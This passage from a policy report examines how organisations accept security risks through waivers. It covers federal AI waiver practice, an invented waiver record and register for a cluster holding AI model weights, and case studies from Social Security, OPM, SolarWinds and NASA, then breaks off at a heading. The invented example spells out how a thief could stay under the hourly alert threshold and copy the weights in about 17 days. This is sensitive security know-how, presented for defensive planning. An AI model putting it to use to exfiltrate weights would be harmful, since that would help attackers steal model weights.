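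Many systems could need a waiver. GovExec (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventory, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that have a significant effect on, among other things, people's rights or safety.

Yet the press has reported only one waiver. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that most of the 28 agencies it contacted around the April 2026 deadline did not mention waivers. The Energy Department was "one of the only agencies" with one in use. The waiver lifted the independent review requirement for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. Oddly, the department rated the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. There seems to be no official total.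 AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of the government's data file, counts answers about each safeguard but gives no number for waivers.

FedScoop's reporting suggests that full compliance does not explain the shortage of waivers. The Energy Department changed two deployed systems from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Veterans Affairs moved four systems back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed an independent review as unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements either. FedScoop reported no waiver for either system, so both appear to have been non-compliant without anyone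 in authority signing for the gap.

The inventory suggests that reclassifying a system may be much easier than getting a waiver. According to AI Analytics, agencies listed 110 systems as "presumed" high-impact but not actually so, which means that the memorandum presumes such systems to be high-impact but an official decided that the presumption doesn't hold. Many of those decisions may be correct, but with 110 of them and only one known waiver, agencies seem to prefer arguing that a rule doesn't apply to admitting that they aren't following it. The tally also shows blank answers on each safeguard for about 71% of the 445 high-impact systems, but OMB requires answers only for fully deployed systems, and many of the 445 are still in development or on trial.

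An agency can also give itself broader waiver powers. A revised Department of Homeland Security AI directive, in effect since September 2026, allows waivers of "any requirement" in it, including its prohibitions on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer must consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver, and cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the clause requires no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

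The department's chief AI officer presumably can't use this clause to avoid M-25-21's yearly certification and public summaries for high-impact AI, because government-wide policy still binds the department. That policy doesn't give the department's own additional prohibitions the same protection. A developer could be in the same position if an outside law governed waivers of some controls and the developer's internal policy governed the rest.

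### A waiver record for one missing control

The invented developer's policy limits how much data may leave any cluster that holds model weights, but the network team has just discovered that the new cluster's switches can't enforce the limit. New switches will take most of 90 days to arrive and be installed. A full waiver record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Waiver | W-07, new training cluster |
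| Missing control | A cap of 20 gigabytes a day on outbound data. The switches cannot count daily totals. |
| Reason | Using another cluster would delay the training run by three months. |
| Effect of the gap | The weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. Copying them out takes 100 days under the cap and 27 minutes at the link's full speed of 10 gigabits per second. |
| Attacker | A criminal group or an employee who controls one engineer's account. The substitutes below would probably not stop a leading state's intelligence service. |
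| Compensating controls | The network team slows the link to 1 gigabit per second, so a full copy takes 4.4 hours. Software alerts the on-call engineer when more than 5 gigabytes leave within an hour, and she cuts the link. An analyst checks the previous day's total every morning and investigates anything above 20 gigabytes. |
| Test | In a drill with dummy data, the engineer cut the link after 13 minutes. About 98 gigabytes had left. |
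| Residual risk | A thief could take part of the weights before the engineer reacts, or all of them if she sleeps through the alert. The developer cannot get them back. The security team guesses that the gap adds 1% to the yearly chance of theft, or about 0.25% over 90 days, and has no data to support the guess. |
| Requested by | Head of training infrastructure (name) |
| Accepted by | Chief information security officer (name and signature), 1 December |
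| Expiry | 1 March. If the cap is not working by then, the network team blocks all outbound traffic. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The CISO ends the waiver early if an intruder takes over any account on the cluster, the alerts fail for more than four hours, the analyst misses two checks in a row, the research team loads a more capable model, or the supplier postpones delivery beyond 1 March. |

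Much of this comes from the four regimes. The card industry's worksheet has fields for the reason, the added risk and the test. The CISO's written approval follows New York's rule, and the early withdrawal has a counterpart in M-25-21. None of the four specifically requires the author to name an attacker. This omission is serious for model weights because RAND defines its security levels by attacker, and a substitute control that stops a careless employee may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service.

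The analyst's morning check is the most important substitute because only it would catch a slow theft. A thief who sent just under 5 gigabytes an hour would never trigger the alert and would have all the weights in about 17 days, but the analyst would see a daily total of nearly 120 gigabytes. A manager who considered the check a minor extra and cancelled it over the December holidays would leave the cluster open to this kind of theft.

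These substitutes would probably fail the card industry's test of giving a similar level of defence, because the cap works automatically, whereas an alert depends on how the engineer who receives it responds. The CISO is therefore accepting some extra risk, which is acknowledged openly in the record. The expiry entry limits the danger of forgetting the waiver, since outbound traffic stops if nobody acts by 1 March, leaving the cluster safer than it was under the waiver.

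### Reading the waivers together

W-07 is a careful record, but it addresses only one control. The developer needs a risk register to see how that control fits with the others.

NIST's Interagency Report 8286, first published in 2020, gives a template for a risk register. Each row describes a risk and has columns for its priority, category, likelihood, impact and overall exposure, the type, cost and description of the response, the risk owner and the status. Staff keep registers for individual systems and combine them at higher levels so that senior leaders can compare cybersecurity risks with financial or legal ones. This requires everyone to use the same scales. For example, the network team and the research team must mean the same thing by a "moderate" likelihood.

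The basic template has no columns for the missing control, the expiry date or the number of renewals. A developer that wants to track waivers should add these, plus a column for what each substitute control depends on. Four rows from the invented developer's register might then look like this.

| Waiver | Where | Missing control | The substitute depends on | Expires | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
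| W-03 | New cluster | Two-person approval for copying weights | The daily cap on outbound data | 28 February | 0 |
| W-07 | New cluster | The daily cap on outbound data | The on-call engineer and the morning analyst | 1 March | 0 |
| W-09 | Older cluster | Automatic lockout after suspicious logins | The on-call engineer | 15 January | 2 |
| W-11 | Office network | Security keys for contractors | The morning analyst | 30 April | 3 |

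The CISO approved W-03 in November partly because the daily cap would slow down a rogue administrator. She removed that protection when she signed W-07 in December. Neither record is wrong by itself, but only someone who reads both entries in the register would see that one administrator could now copy the weights without a colleague's approval and send them out as fast as the slowed link allows.

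The register also shows that two waivers depend on the same engineer and two on the same analyst. If an incident on the older cluster keeps the engineer busy for an evening, the fastest protection under W-07 is unavailable during that time.

### What twelve waivers add up to

Suppose the register holds twelve open waivers, and each adds a 1% chance per year that someone steals the weights. For each waiver, the chance of getting through the year without a theft by that route is 99%, or 0.99. If the twelve are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, which is about 0.886. The chance of at least one theft is the rest:

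1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.114, or 11.4%.

Twelve people could each sign a waiver for what looks like a small risk, and together they would have accepted about a one-in-nine chance that at least one of those risks occurs. No single record would contain that combined figure, and possibly nobody at the developer would have agreed to it.

Expiry dates make a large difference. If every waiver ended after 90 days and the developer had fixed each gap by then, the same calculation would give about 2.9% for the year, compared with about 30% over three years if all twelve stayed open.

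The twelve risks are probably not independent, though. A single intruder might use several of the gaps, so that the same theft counts against more than one waiver. The total risk ranges from 1%, if one event accounts for all twelve, to 12%, if the thefts never overlap. So 11.4% is close to the worst case, as long as each 1% is correct.

Each 1% figure may be correct only if the other controls are in place, because each author estimates the effect of one missing control and tends to assume that the others work. In an invented example using W-03 and W-07, there is a 10% chance each year that an attacker takes over an administrator's account on the cluster. Two-person approval would stop nine out of ten such attackers, and the daily cap would stop nine out of ten of the rest.

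| State of the cluster | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Both controls work | 0.1% |
| One is missing | 1% |
| Both are missing | 10% |

Someone who read the two records separately and treated the risks as independent would expect about 2%. The actual figure in this example is five times higher because each control was the backup for the other. Good substitute controls would lower it, unless the substitute for one missing control is the other missing control. This is the strongest reason to require a review of the whole register before anyone signs a new waiver, and to refuse some waivers that would be reasonable on their own.

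These percentages are unreliable because nobody has enough data on thefts of model weights to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. The calculation is still useful for comparing twelve waivers with three, or a 90-day gap with a three-year one, because those comparisons depend less on the exact starting number.

### Renewal without new evidence

On 1 March, the head of training infrastructure may ask to extend W-07 by another 90 days and point out that nothing has gone wrong. That is very weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of going 90 days without a theft is about 99.8% if the yearly chance of theft is 1%, and still about 97.4% if the yearly chance is 10%. The developer might also have failed to notice a theft, particularly if the waived control was the one that would have revealed it.

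The first waiver depended on a promise that the switches would work by March, which turned out to be wrong. The CISO therefore has reason to doubt the date in the new request, and the longer exposure increases the total risk even if the yearly risk stays the same.

New evidence could be a second drill, a search of the outbound logs since December, an outside team's attempt to send dummy data out without triggering the alerts, or a delivery receipt for the switches. Any of these could justify a renewal or show that the waiver should end. If the request repeats the old text with a new date, the signer is probably approving it because she approved it last time. Waivers can stay in force for years this way. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, investigators found that NASA had left many of its waivers unreviewed for a decade or more.

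A sensible policy would make each renewal harder than the last by requiring a new test of the substitute controls and a more senior signature. W-11 is already on its third renewal. Unless somebody has ordered the contractors' security keys, the developer has effectively accepted that risk for good, and it should either record the acceptance as permanent or cut off the contractors' access until the keys arrive.

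## What has gone wrong when known risks were accepted?

Many well-known security and safety failures involved risks that someone had already documented. In four cases, public documents show which control was missing, who decided to proceed without it, and what reason they gave. The cases are the US Social Security Administration in 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) around its 2015 breach, the software company SolarWinds, and NASA before it lost two space shuttles. In some of these cases, the decision is less closely linked to the harm than people often assume. Nobody has confirmed any harm from the Social Security decision, and the best-known OPM and SolarWinds documents date from after the intruders got in.

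### Social Security and "all risks"

The Social Security Administration's NUMIDENT master file holds what people submit when they apply for a Social Security number, including their birth date, citizenship and parents' names. In June 2025, staff affiliated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to modernise government technology, asked for a copy to be placed in a cloud environment that they would run themselves.

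Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, brought the decision to light. His lawyers set out his account, citing internal emails and forms, in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says* (Nehamas, 2025) drew on the exhibits. NPR's reporters saw the risk form and the signed decision, as they explain in Michigan Public's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* (2025). The wording of the main documents is therefore fairly well established. Borges's conclusions from them, including that officials may have broken several laws, are allegations.

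| Date in 2025 | Step, according to the documents |
|---|---|
| 10 June | John Solly, a DOGE-affiliated engineer, asks for a cloud environment that can hold NUMIDENT data. |
| 11 June | The request changes to a test environment, and then to full administrative access. |
| 12 June | A career official sends a "Risk Acceptance Request Form" to Aram Moghaddassi, the chief information officer, who previously worked with DOGE. |
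| 16 June | Joe Cunningham, the acting chief information security officer, writes that the request "poses a high risk" and that policy requires the chief information officer to sign for it. |
| 23–24 June | Officials grant administrative access but hold back the data until they understand how to monitor it. |
| 25 June | Cunningham asks Michael Russo, a DOGE-aligned adviser, to approve the transfer of live data. Russo replies "Approved" within half an hour. |
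| 15 July | Moghaddassi signs a provisional authorization to operate. |

The House Oversight Democrats (2025) dated the form 12 July in a letter to the agency's inspector general. This is probably a mistake, since the emails about the form are from June. The date matters because, if June is right, the warnings came before the copy was made.

The agency's policy required a specialist infrastructure division to administer its cloud systems, and the request would have removed that control. Staff wrote on the form that the environment had no authorization to operate. They also wrote that the engineers could import NUMIDENT and, because the cloud was an extension of the agency's own network, other live data. The engineers could make services publicly accessible or start ones that the government hadn't approved. Staff warned of a "catastrophic impact" if an outsider got into NUMIDENT, and recommended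 keeping live data out, involving the infrastructure division and getting an authorization.

Moghaddassi wrote on 15 July that the "business need is higher than the security risk" and that he accepted "all risks". The agency's policy seems to have given him the authority to do this. But he compared only the project's benefits with its risks. Because staff had suggested a safer way to do the project, the relevant question was how much more the agency would gain from live records than from sanitized ones, and his statement didn't address it. Borges later heard that the purpose was to improve how the agency exchanges data with the rest of government. That work may have needed live records, but nobody has publicly explained why it would.

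"All risks" is also too broad to show whether Moghaddassi had studied the form or even opened it. He could have signed a more specific statement, though that is much harder to do, saying that the engineers might accidentally expose the file to the public, that the infrastructure division would not be there to catch the error, and that he chose to proceed.

The minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wrote that an internal assessment put the likelihood of a breach with "catastrophic adverse effect" at between 35 and 65 percent. CyberScoop described this as a previously unreported whistleblower claim. The figure may not have been calculated. Borges's lawyers give the form's risk score as 15, which would fit a grid that multiplies a likelihood of three out of five by an impact of five. In that case, "35 to 65 percent" is probably just the grid's middle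 band, meaning "medium". The published sentence also gives no time period, so the likelihood could be for a month or for the life of the system. Even so, a signer who saw "medium" next to "catastrophic" should have asked for a better estimate before accepting the risk.

The agency also seems to have moved the data before authorizing the system, although authorization is supposed to come before operation. According to Borges, Russo approved the transfer 20 days before Moghaddassi signed the authorization. Russo had been chief information officer earlier in the year but was by then an adviser, so his one-word reply does not look like the signature Cunningham had described as necessary.

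Moghaddassi may also have had a conflict of interest. In August 2025, an employee told Borges that Moghaddassi owned the two cloud accounts, that the infrastructure division did not manage them, and that they were "self-administered". NIST separates the authorizing official from the system owner to prevent this kind of conflict. If the employee was right, Moghaddassi filled both roles, or nearly did.

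Borges should have been an obvious check, because his job covered the security of the agency's data. He says that DOGE staff left him out of the discussions, that he raised concerns with his superiors on 6 August, and that the agency's lawyers then advised employees not to answer his questions.

### What others have established about the copy

The agency disputes that the data was exposed. A spokesman told Nehamas that the data was in a longstanding environment "walled off from the internet", that senior career officials had administrative access, and that the agency's security team oversaw it. MeriTalk reported that the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, called it a secured server under standard security practices and said the agency had detected no unauthorized access to NUMIDENT. The agency's statements conflict directly with the employee's description of self-administered accounts,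 and no outside body has publicly settled which is correct. Borges did not claim that anyone had breached or misused the copy.

The agency's statement that it had detected nothing is only as reassuring as its ability to detect problems, and a later admission weakened that reassurance. In March 2025, the agency had assured a federal court in Maryland that its safeguards kept private servers out of its systems. In January 2026, the government filed corrections, which Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in that case, forwarded to the appeals court. The government disclosed that DOGE team members had shared data for about ten days in March 2025 through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved. The agency hadn't known about this until its recent review, and it still could not determine what they had shared or whether the data was still on Cloudflare. The government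 also disclosed that one team member had searched personal records on the morning of 24 March, four days after the court ordered the agency to cut off access.

These are the government's own admissions, so they carry more weight than allegations. But they concern events in the spring of 2025, not the cloud copy, a distinction Borges also drew in an interview that WGBH carried.

Bisignano (2026) told the Senate Finance Committee in February that an exhaustive search had found no evidence that staff shared data with a political advocacy group that had approached two DOGE team members. He also said that in the agency's authorization process, staff assess controls and identify gaps "prior to any information being used". If that process applied in June 2025, Borges's documents suggest that officials did not follow it. FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*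 reports that two Democratic senators later complained of "inadequate responses" from Bisignano.

The courts have not ruled on the copy. The plaintiffs in the case over DOGE's access originally argued that giving DOGE staff the personal data was itself unlawful, whether or not anyone misused it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat*, 2026). In April 2026, the Fourth Circuit appeals court lifted the order that had restricted access, largely because the Supreme Court had already suspended it. Neither court decided whether DOGE's actions were lawful, according to MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount*. The Fourth Circuit majority called the January admissions "alarming", but it was reviewing the evidence from spring 2025, before the copy existed. By June, the trial judge had opened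 discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, into whether DOGE had flouted her orders. She declined to reverse that decision (Dreid, *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*, 2026).

An investigation by the agency's inspector general may bear more directly on the copy. In March 2026, a second whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he had NUMIDENT and another database, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and planned to share them with his new employer. The inspector general opened an inquiry, and the agency said the engineer and the company had also denied the claim, according to the Office of Rep. Larson's *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed data* (2026). Nothing public ties this allegation to the cloud copy. The watchdog group American Oversight has sued for the agency's emails after receiving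 no documents, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, covers six agencies, not including Social Security. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, could not determine how much access DOGE teams had received at the four agencies that had set them up, because those agencies supplied incomplete information. This suggests that auditors may struggle to reconstruct such a decision a year later.

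### OPM extends every deadline at once

At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, the missing control was the security assessment. Federal rules then required agencies to reassess and reauthorize each major system at least every three years. In November 2014, OPM's inspector general reported that 21 of the agency's 47 major systems had been due for reauthorization that year, and that 11 of them had missed the deadline and were running without a valid authorization. Those 11 included shared networks and servers that supported about two-thirds of OPM's systems.

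The inspector general recommended that OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting the eleven systems down. She kept them running and later defended the decision to Congress by pointing to the services that depended on them. That was reasonable, since OPM pays federal pensions. Most of the OPM case was simple non-compliance, but keeping an unassessed system running because people need it is still a decision to accept risk, and without an assessment nobody could say what the risk was.

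In April 2015, the office of Donna Seymour, chief information officer at the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM), issued a memorandum extending every system authorization that had already expired or would expire through September 2016. The recorded reason was that OPM was moving its systems to new infrastructure and would have to authorize them all again afterwards, so assessing them twice would waste scarce staff time.

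The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used one memorandum to extend the security authorizations of its systems, on the grounds that it would soon move them to a new computing environment. A payroll database and a file of security clearances therefore received the same extra time for the same reason, with no separate judgement about each. There was some sense in not fully assessing an environment that would soon be retired, but OPM was going to keep its most sensitive files there until the move was over, and its inspector general doubted that the agency had a realistic budget or schedule for the move. He also objected that federal rules did not allow a blanket extension, and warned that up to 23 systems could end up without a thorough assessment.

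In the OPM breach, intruders whom US officials linked to China took personnel records on about 4.2 million people and background-investigation records on 21.5 million, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The extension could not have caused the breach, although people often cite it as a cause. The intruders took the background files in the summer of 2014 and the personnel records that December, months before the April 2015 memorandum. OPM discovered the intrusion in the same month as the memorandum.

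The lapsed authorizations are a more plausible contributor, though still an indirect one. The inspector general had also found that none of the 47 major systems required staff to log in with their government smart cards. In 2016, the majority staff of the House oversight committee concluded that earlier use of two-step login could have prevented or limited the theft. A proper assessment would have brought that gap to an authorizing official's attention. The official might still not have acted, since the inspector general had been complaining about OPM's security for years.

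### SolarWinds and a form for the backlog

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into Orion updates in 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies.

In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's defences. Among other documents, the SEC cited an internal risk acceptance form from September 2020, which it alleged had been sent to Brown and others. The form covered older security problems in the company's Orion software, which were accepted because new issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve" them.

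The stated reason is the engineers' workload, with no mention of how dangerous the problems were. Every software company has more known flaws than it can fix this month, so accepting some of them is normal, but whoever accepts them should rank the flaws and explain why these ones can wait. A staff shortage would justify accepting a disastrous bug as well as a trivial one, and it becomes a stronger justification as security gets worse.

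The tainted Orion updates went out between March and June 2020, months before the form, so the form did not cause the attack. Nor did the SEC show that the attackers had used the flaws the form covered. It alleged that they first got in through the company's remote-access set-up in early 2019. An engineer had warned in 2018 that this set-up was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do more or less anything without detection until it was too late. The SEC described the warning as an internal presentation, not as a formally accepted risk, so the more dangerous gap may well have been documented less formally.

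In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He rejected the theory that weak cybersecurity breaches the law on internal accounting controls, and he dismissed the claims about the company's disclosures after the attack. He let the SEC proceed with a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website, which described strong passwords and access controls. A judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the statement was false or that anyone had accepted a risk improperly. In November 2025, the SEC dropped the rest of the case and can't bring the same claims again, so no court ever tested the risk acceptance form.

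Security executives argued in briefs supporting the defence that lawsuits like the SEC's against SolarWinds would discourage staff from describing weaknesses candidly in writing. They had an interest in saying so, but the worry is fair, because a lawyer could easily conclude from the SEC's complaint that it is safest not to put risk acceptances in writing. However, the fraud claim that survived concerned the difference between what SolarWinds told the public and what its staff told each other. A company can fix that by making its public statements more modest, without giving up written records.

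### NASA before *Challenger*

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through one of these rings in a nozzle joint and damaged its backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a *launch constraint*, which formally barred flights until someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

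On the next flight, on 28 January 1986, a booster joint on *Challenger* failed and all seven crew members died. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found no record of a waiver for this flight, or even of a constraint. The failed joint was between two motor sections, while the nozzle joint had prompted the earlier constraint. But NASA had seen O-ring damage in both kinds of joint, and the commission treated them as parts of the same long-running problem.

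Mulloy had some evidence for his reasoning. Shuttles had returned safely with eroded seals, tests suggested that a ring would hold even with more damage than anyone had seen, and each joint had a backup ring. He told the commission that erosion had become an accepted and expected condition, so engineers no longer had to treat it as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, disputed one version of this argument. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so Feynman considered the erosion a sign that something was wrong, not a margin of safety.

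Six good flights proved much less than they seemed to. Suppose that the damaged seals gave each flight a 10% chance of disaster, which nobody would knowingly accept. The chance of six safe flights in a row would still be

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53,

or slightly better than even. Mulloy's record of success was about what one would expect from a coin toss even if the shuttle had been appallingly dangerous. Estimates within NASA varied wildly too. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

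News of the waivers also did not reach the people with the authority to stop the launch. The commission found that neither Jesse Moore, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, nor Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager below him, knew of the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the forecast cold. Mulloy and others at NASA challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Moore and Aldrich did not hear about the dispute either.

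### *Columbia*, and how a deviation becomes normal

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and punched a hole in its wing. The shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, yet foam had come off on most of the flights for which investigators had usable pictures. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to regard the foam as a maintenance problem. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, they cleared the next flight and then *Columbia*'s while the inquiry into that strike was still open.

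The board also found that 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 items in the gravest categories, in which failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, had waivers (about 77%). Over 1,160 of those waivers, more than 36%, had gone ten years without a review. The board took this as a sign that NASA wasn't actively monitoring changes in risk.

NASA's rules asked for backups wherever possible, but some parts of a spacecraft, such as a wing, can't have one, so many of the 3,233 waivers recorded a fact of the design. The ten-year figure is more serious, because a part that was safe enough in 1990 had aged by 2003, and the engineers who knew why it was safe enough may have retired.

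In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase *normalisation of deviance* for the process behind the O-ring decisions. A group examines a result that violates its own expectations, decides that it is tolerable and carries on. That decision then becomes the baseline for judging the next, slightly worse result. Vaughan argues that this happened mostly without anyone breaking the rules. Managers held the required reviews, engineers wrote the required analyses, and NASA kept approving flights. People who blame reckless officials for ignoring procedure therefore tend to draw the wrong lesson.

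Some scholars have thought this account too kind to the managers, who were under heavy schedule pressure and pushed back hard against the Thiokol engineers. But the two accounts are compatible. People under schedule pressure have a reason to want the reassuring answer, and they can justify it respectably by pointing to many earlier waivers.

### Faults that recur

In three of the cases, the person or office that decided also had something to gain. Mulloy managed the boosters that the constraint would have grounded. OPM's chief information officer extended deadlines that her own office was responsible for helping the agency meet, and Moghaddassi apparently owned the accounts that he authorized. None of this shows bad faith, but it does suggest that separating the roles on paper isn't enough if refusing would stop the signer's own work. SolarWinds is harder to place because the public record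 has much more detail on the form's wording than on who approved it.

All four cases involved weak risk estimates, but better ones would probably have helped less than people hope. NASA had estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand, and managers believed the more reassuring one. More often, the decisions lacked a comparison with the next-best option, such as using sanitized data at Social Security or waiting for warmer weather at Cape Canaveral. A signer can make that comparison without a precise risk estimate.

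Renewal was nearly automatic at NASA and fully automatic at OPM, where the memorandum extended even authorizations that had not yet expired. Both organisations had a rule meant to force a new review, but the official it was supposed to put pressure on could set it aside by signing a document.

Moore and Aldrich might well have stopped the *Challenger* launch if the warnings had reached them, which supports the usual advice to get bad news to the top. Better reporting would not have changed much at Social Security, where staff identified the danger within two days, put it on the right form and sent it to the right person, who signed anyway. Preventing that would have required someone with the power to refuse, or a rule that some gaps cannot be accepted at all, and the agency's career staff had neither.

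### Harmless waivers leave little record

These four cases are a very biased sample. Each became public because something had already gone badly wrong or because an insider complained, while waivers that expire after engineers fix the gap don't lead to hearings. Most accepted risks almost certainly don't end in disaster, even though these cases suggest otherwise.

The *Columbia* board's count is useful because it includes the waivers that did no harm. Thousands of critical items had waivers, and the shuttle flew 113 times with two losses, so a waiver picked at random from NASA's list would very probably be one that never hurt anybody. This doesn't show that the waivers were good decisions, just as six safe flights didn't show that the seals were sound. But it means that we can learn from these cases how risk acceptance fails, not how often. To learn how often, somebody would have to follow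 every waiver in a register from the day it was signed and compare them with similar gaps where the organisation stopped work instead. The delays from stopping work are just as hard to see, since a project that lost four months to a refused waiver rarely makes the news.

The bias also runs in the other direction for theft, which, unlike a rocket explosion, can go undetected. Intruders at OPM copied millions of files months before anyone noticed, and the Social Security Administration still doesn't know what its staff put on an outside server. Some of the waivers that look harmless today may have let someone in.

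## Who inside a frontier AI developer could accept the risk of stolen model weights?

In the invented register, the chief information security officer (CISO) accepted the risk of both missing controls on the new cluster. It is hard to find out whether a CISO at a real AI developer could do the same, because developers' published rules mostly concern a different decision.

When a developer decides whether to keep training a model, use it internally or release it, somebody weighs what the model can do against all its safeguards and accepts the remaining risk. Whether the cluster may hold the weights without two-person approval until the end of February is a much narrower question. Most of the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI name a person or body that accepts a model's overall risk, but none appears to name anyone who may accept the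 risk of a single missing control.

Waiving a single control can undermine an earlier decision to accept a model's overall risk. If a chief executive approves a model in April based on a list of working controls, and a manager waives one of them in June, the approval rests on a list that is no longer accurate. Companies also tend to review a model's overall risk shortly before release, but the weights may be worth stealing months earlier.

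### Anthropic: two people approve the Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which appears to be the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They must then promptly share the report, their decision and the internal criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term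 Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

The board and the trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, that is, when Anthropic relies on the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

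Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Since both must approve a report, the RSO can presumably block one. But the RSO is also an employee, and the policy doesn't bar the RSO from running research. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

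### A four-month gap under Anthropic's policy

Suppose Anthropic's latest Risk Report said that access to the weights required two-person approval, but a new cluster did not support it. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. Because reports are three to six months apart, the control could be missing for four months and restored before the next one. Readers would then learn of the lapse only afterwards, and only if someone at Anthropic considered it noteworthy. The Responsible Scaling Officer would probably decide that, since they make the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

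Anthropic also writes that it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk, but it expressly distinguishes these from temporary changes, and most waivers are temporary. This leniency is reasonable for a filter on a model's answers, which could probably fail for a day without causing a disaster, but much less reasonable for the weights, which a thief could steal in a day.

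The policy doesn't require anyone to sign for the deviation. The RSO does approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which arguably include loading weights onto a faulty cluster, although the phrase more naturally refers to decisions about whole models. An RSO could therefore probably claim the authority to sign for individual gaps, but could also decline to do so.

The board might also learn of the gap through staff, who can report suspected non-compliance anonymously. Anthropic must investigate these reports, and the board receives quarterly updates on them. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. A gap that staff report is therefore more likely to reach the board than one that a manager documented and approved.

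Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust. A temporary departure from a described practice therefore looks easier than a rewrite, unlike at the invented developer, where rewriting the rule was the easier option.

Anthropic has also moved away from the specific lists of controls that earlier versions of the policy attached to each AI Safety Level. For future models, the company finds such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what argument a developer can make about the risk and which attackers that argument has to cover. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or equally robust ones. The change is defensible because lists of controls go out of date, but nobody needs a waiver for a missing control that the policy doesn't require. The gap becomes a weakness in a long argument, and the people who approve the argument may not notice it.

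One promising candidate for hearing waiver requests is the Executive Risk Council, which Anthropic proposed in a non-binding security plan published in October 2024 and still hosted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The council, "sponsored by executive leadership to oversee security programs", would follow ISO 27001 and periodically review whether the security programme was meeting its obligations. Anthropic did not list the council's members or state that it could accept risks, and version 3.4 does not mention it. This is a guess, but the council may well exist and regularly approve exceptions.

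The plan also uses the term "compensating control", though it means the vetting of trusted partners whose work needs looser safeguards on the model. Anthropic was clearly familiar with the idea of replacing one safeguard with another, but it has not published who may approve replacing one that protects the weights.

### OpenAI names the person who accepts residual risk

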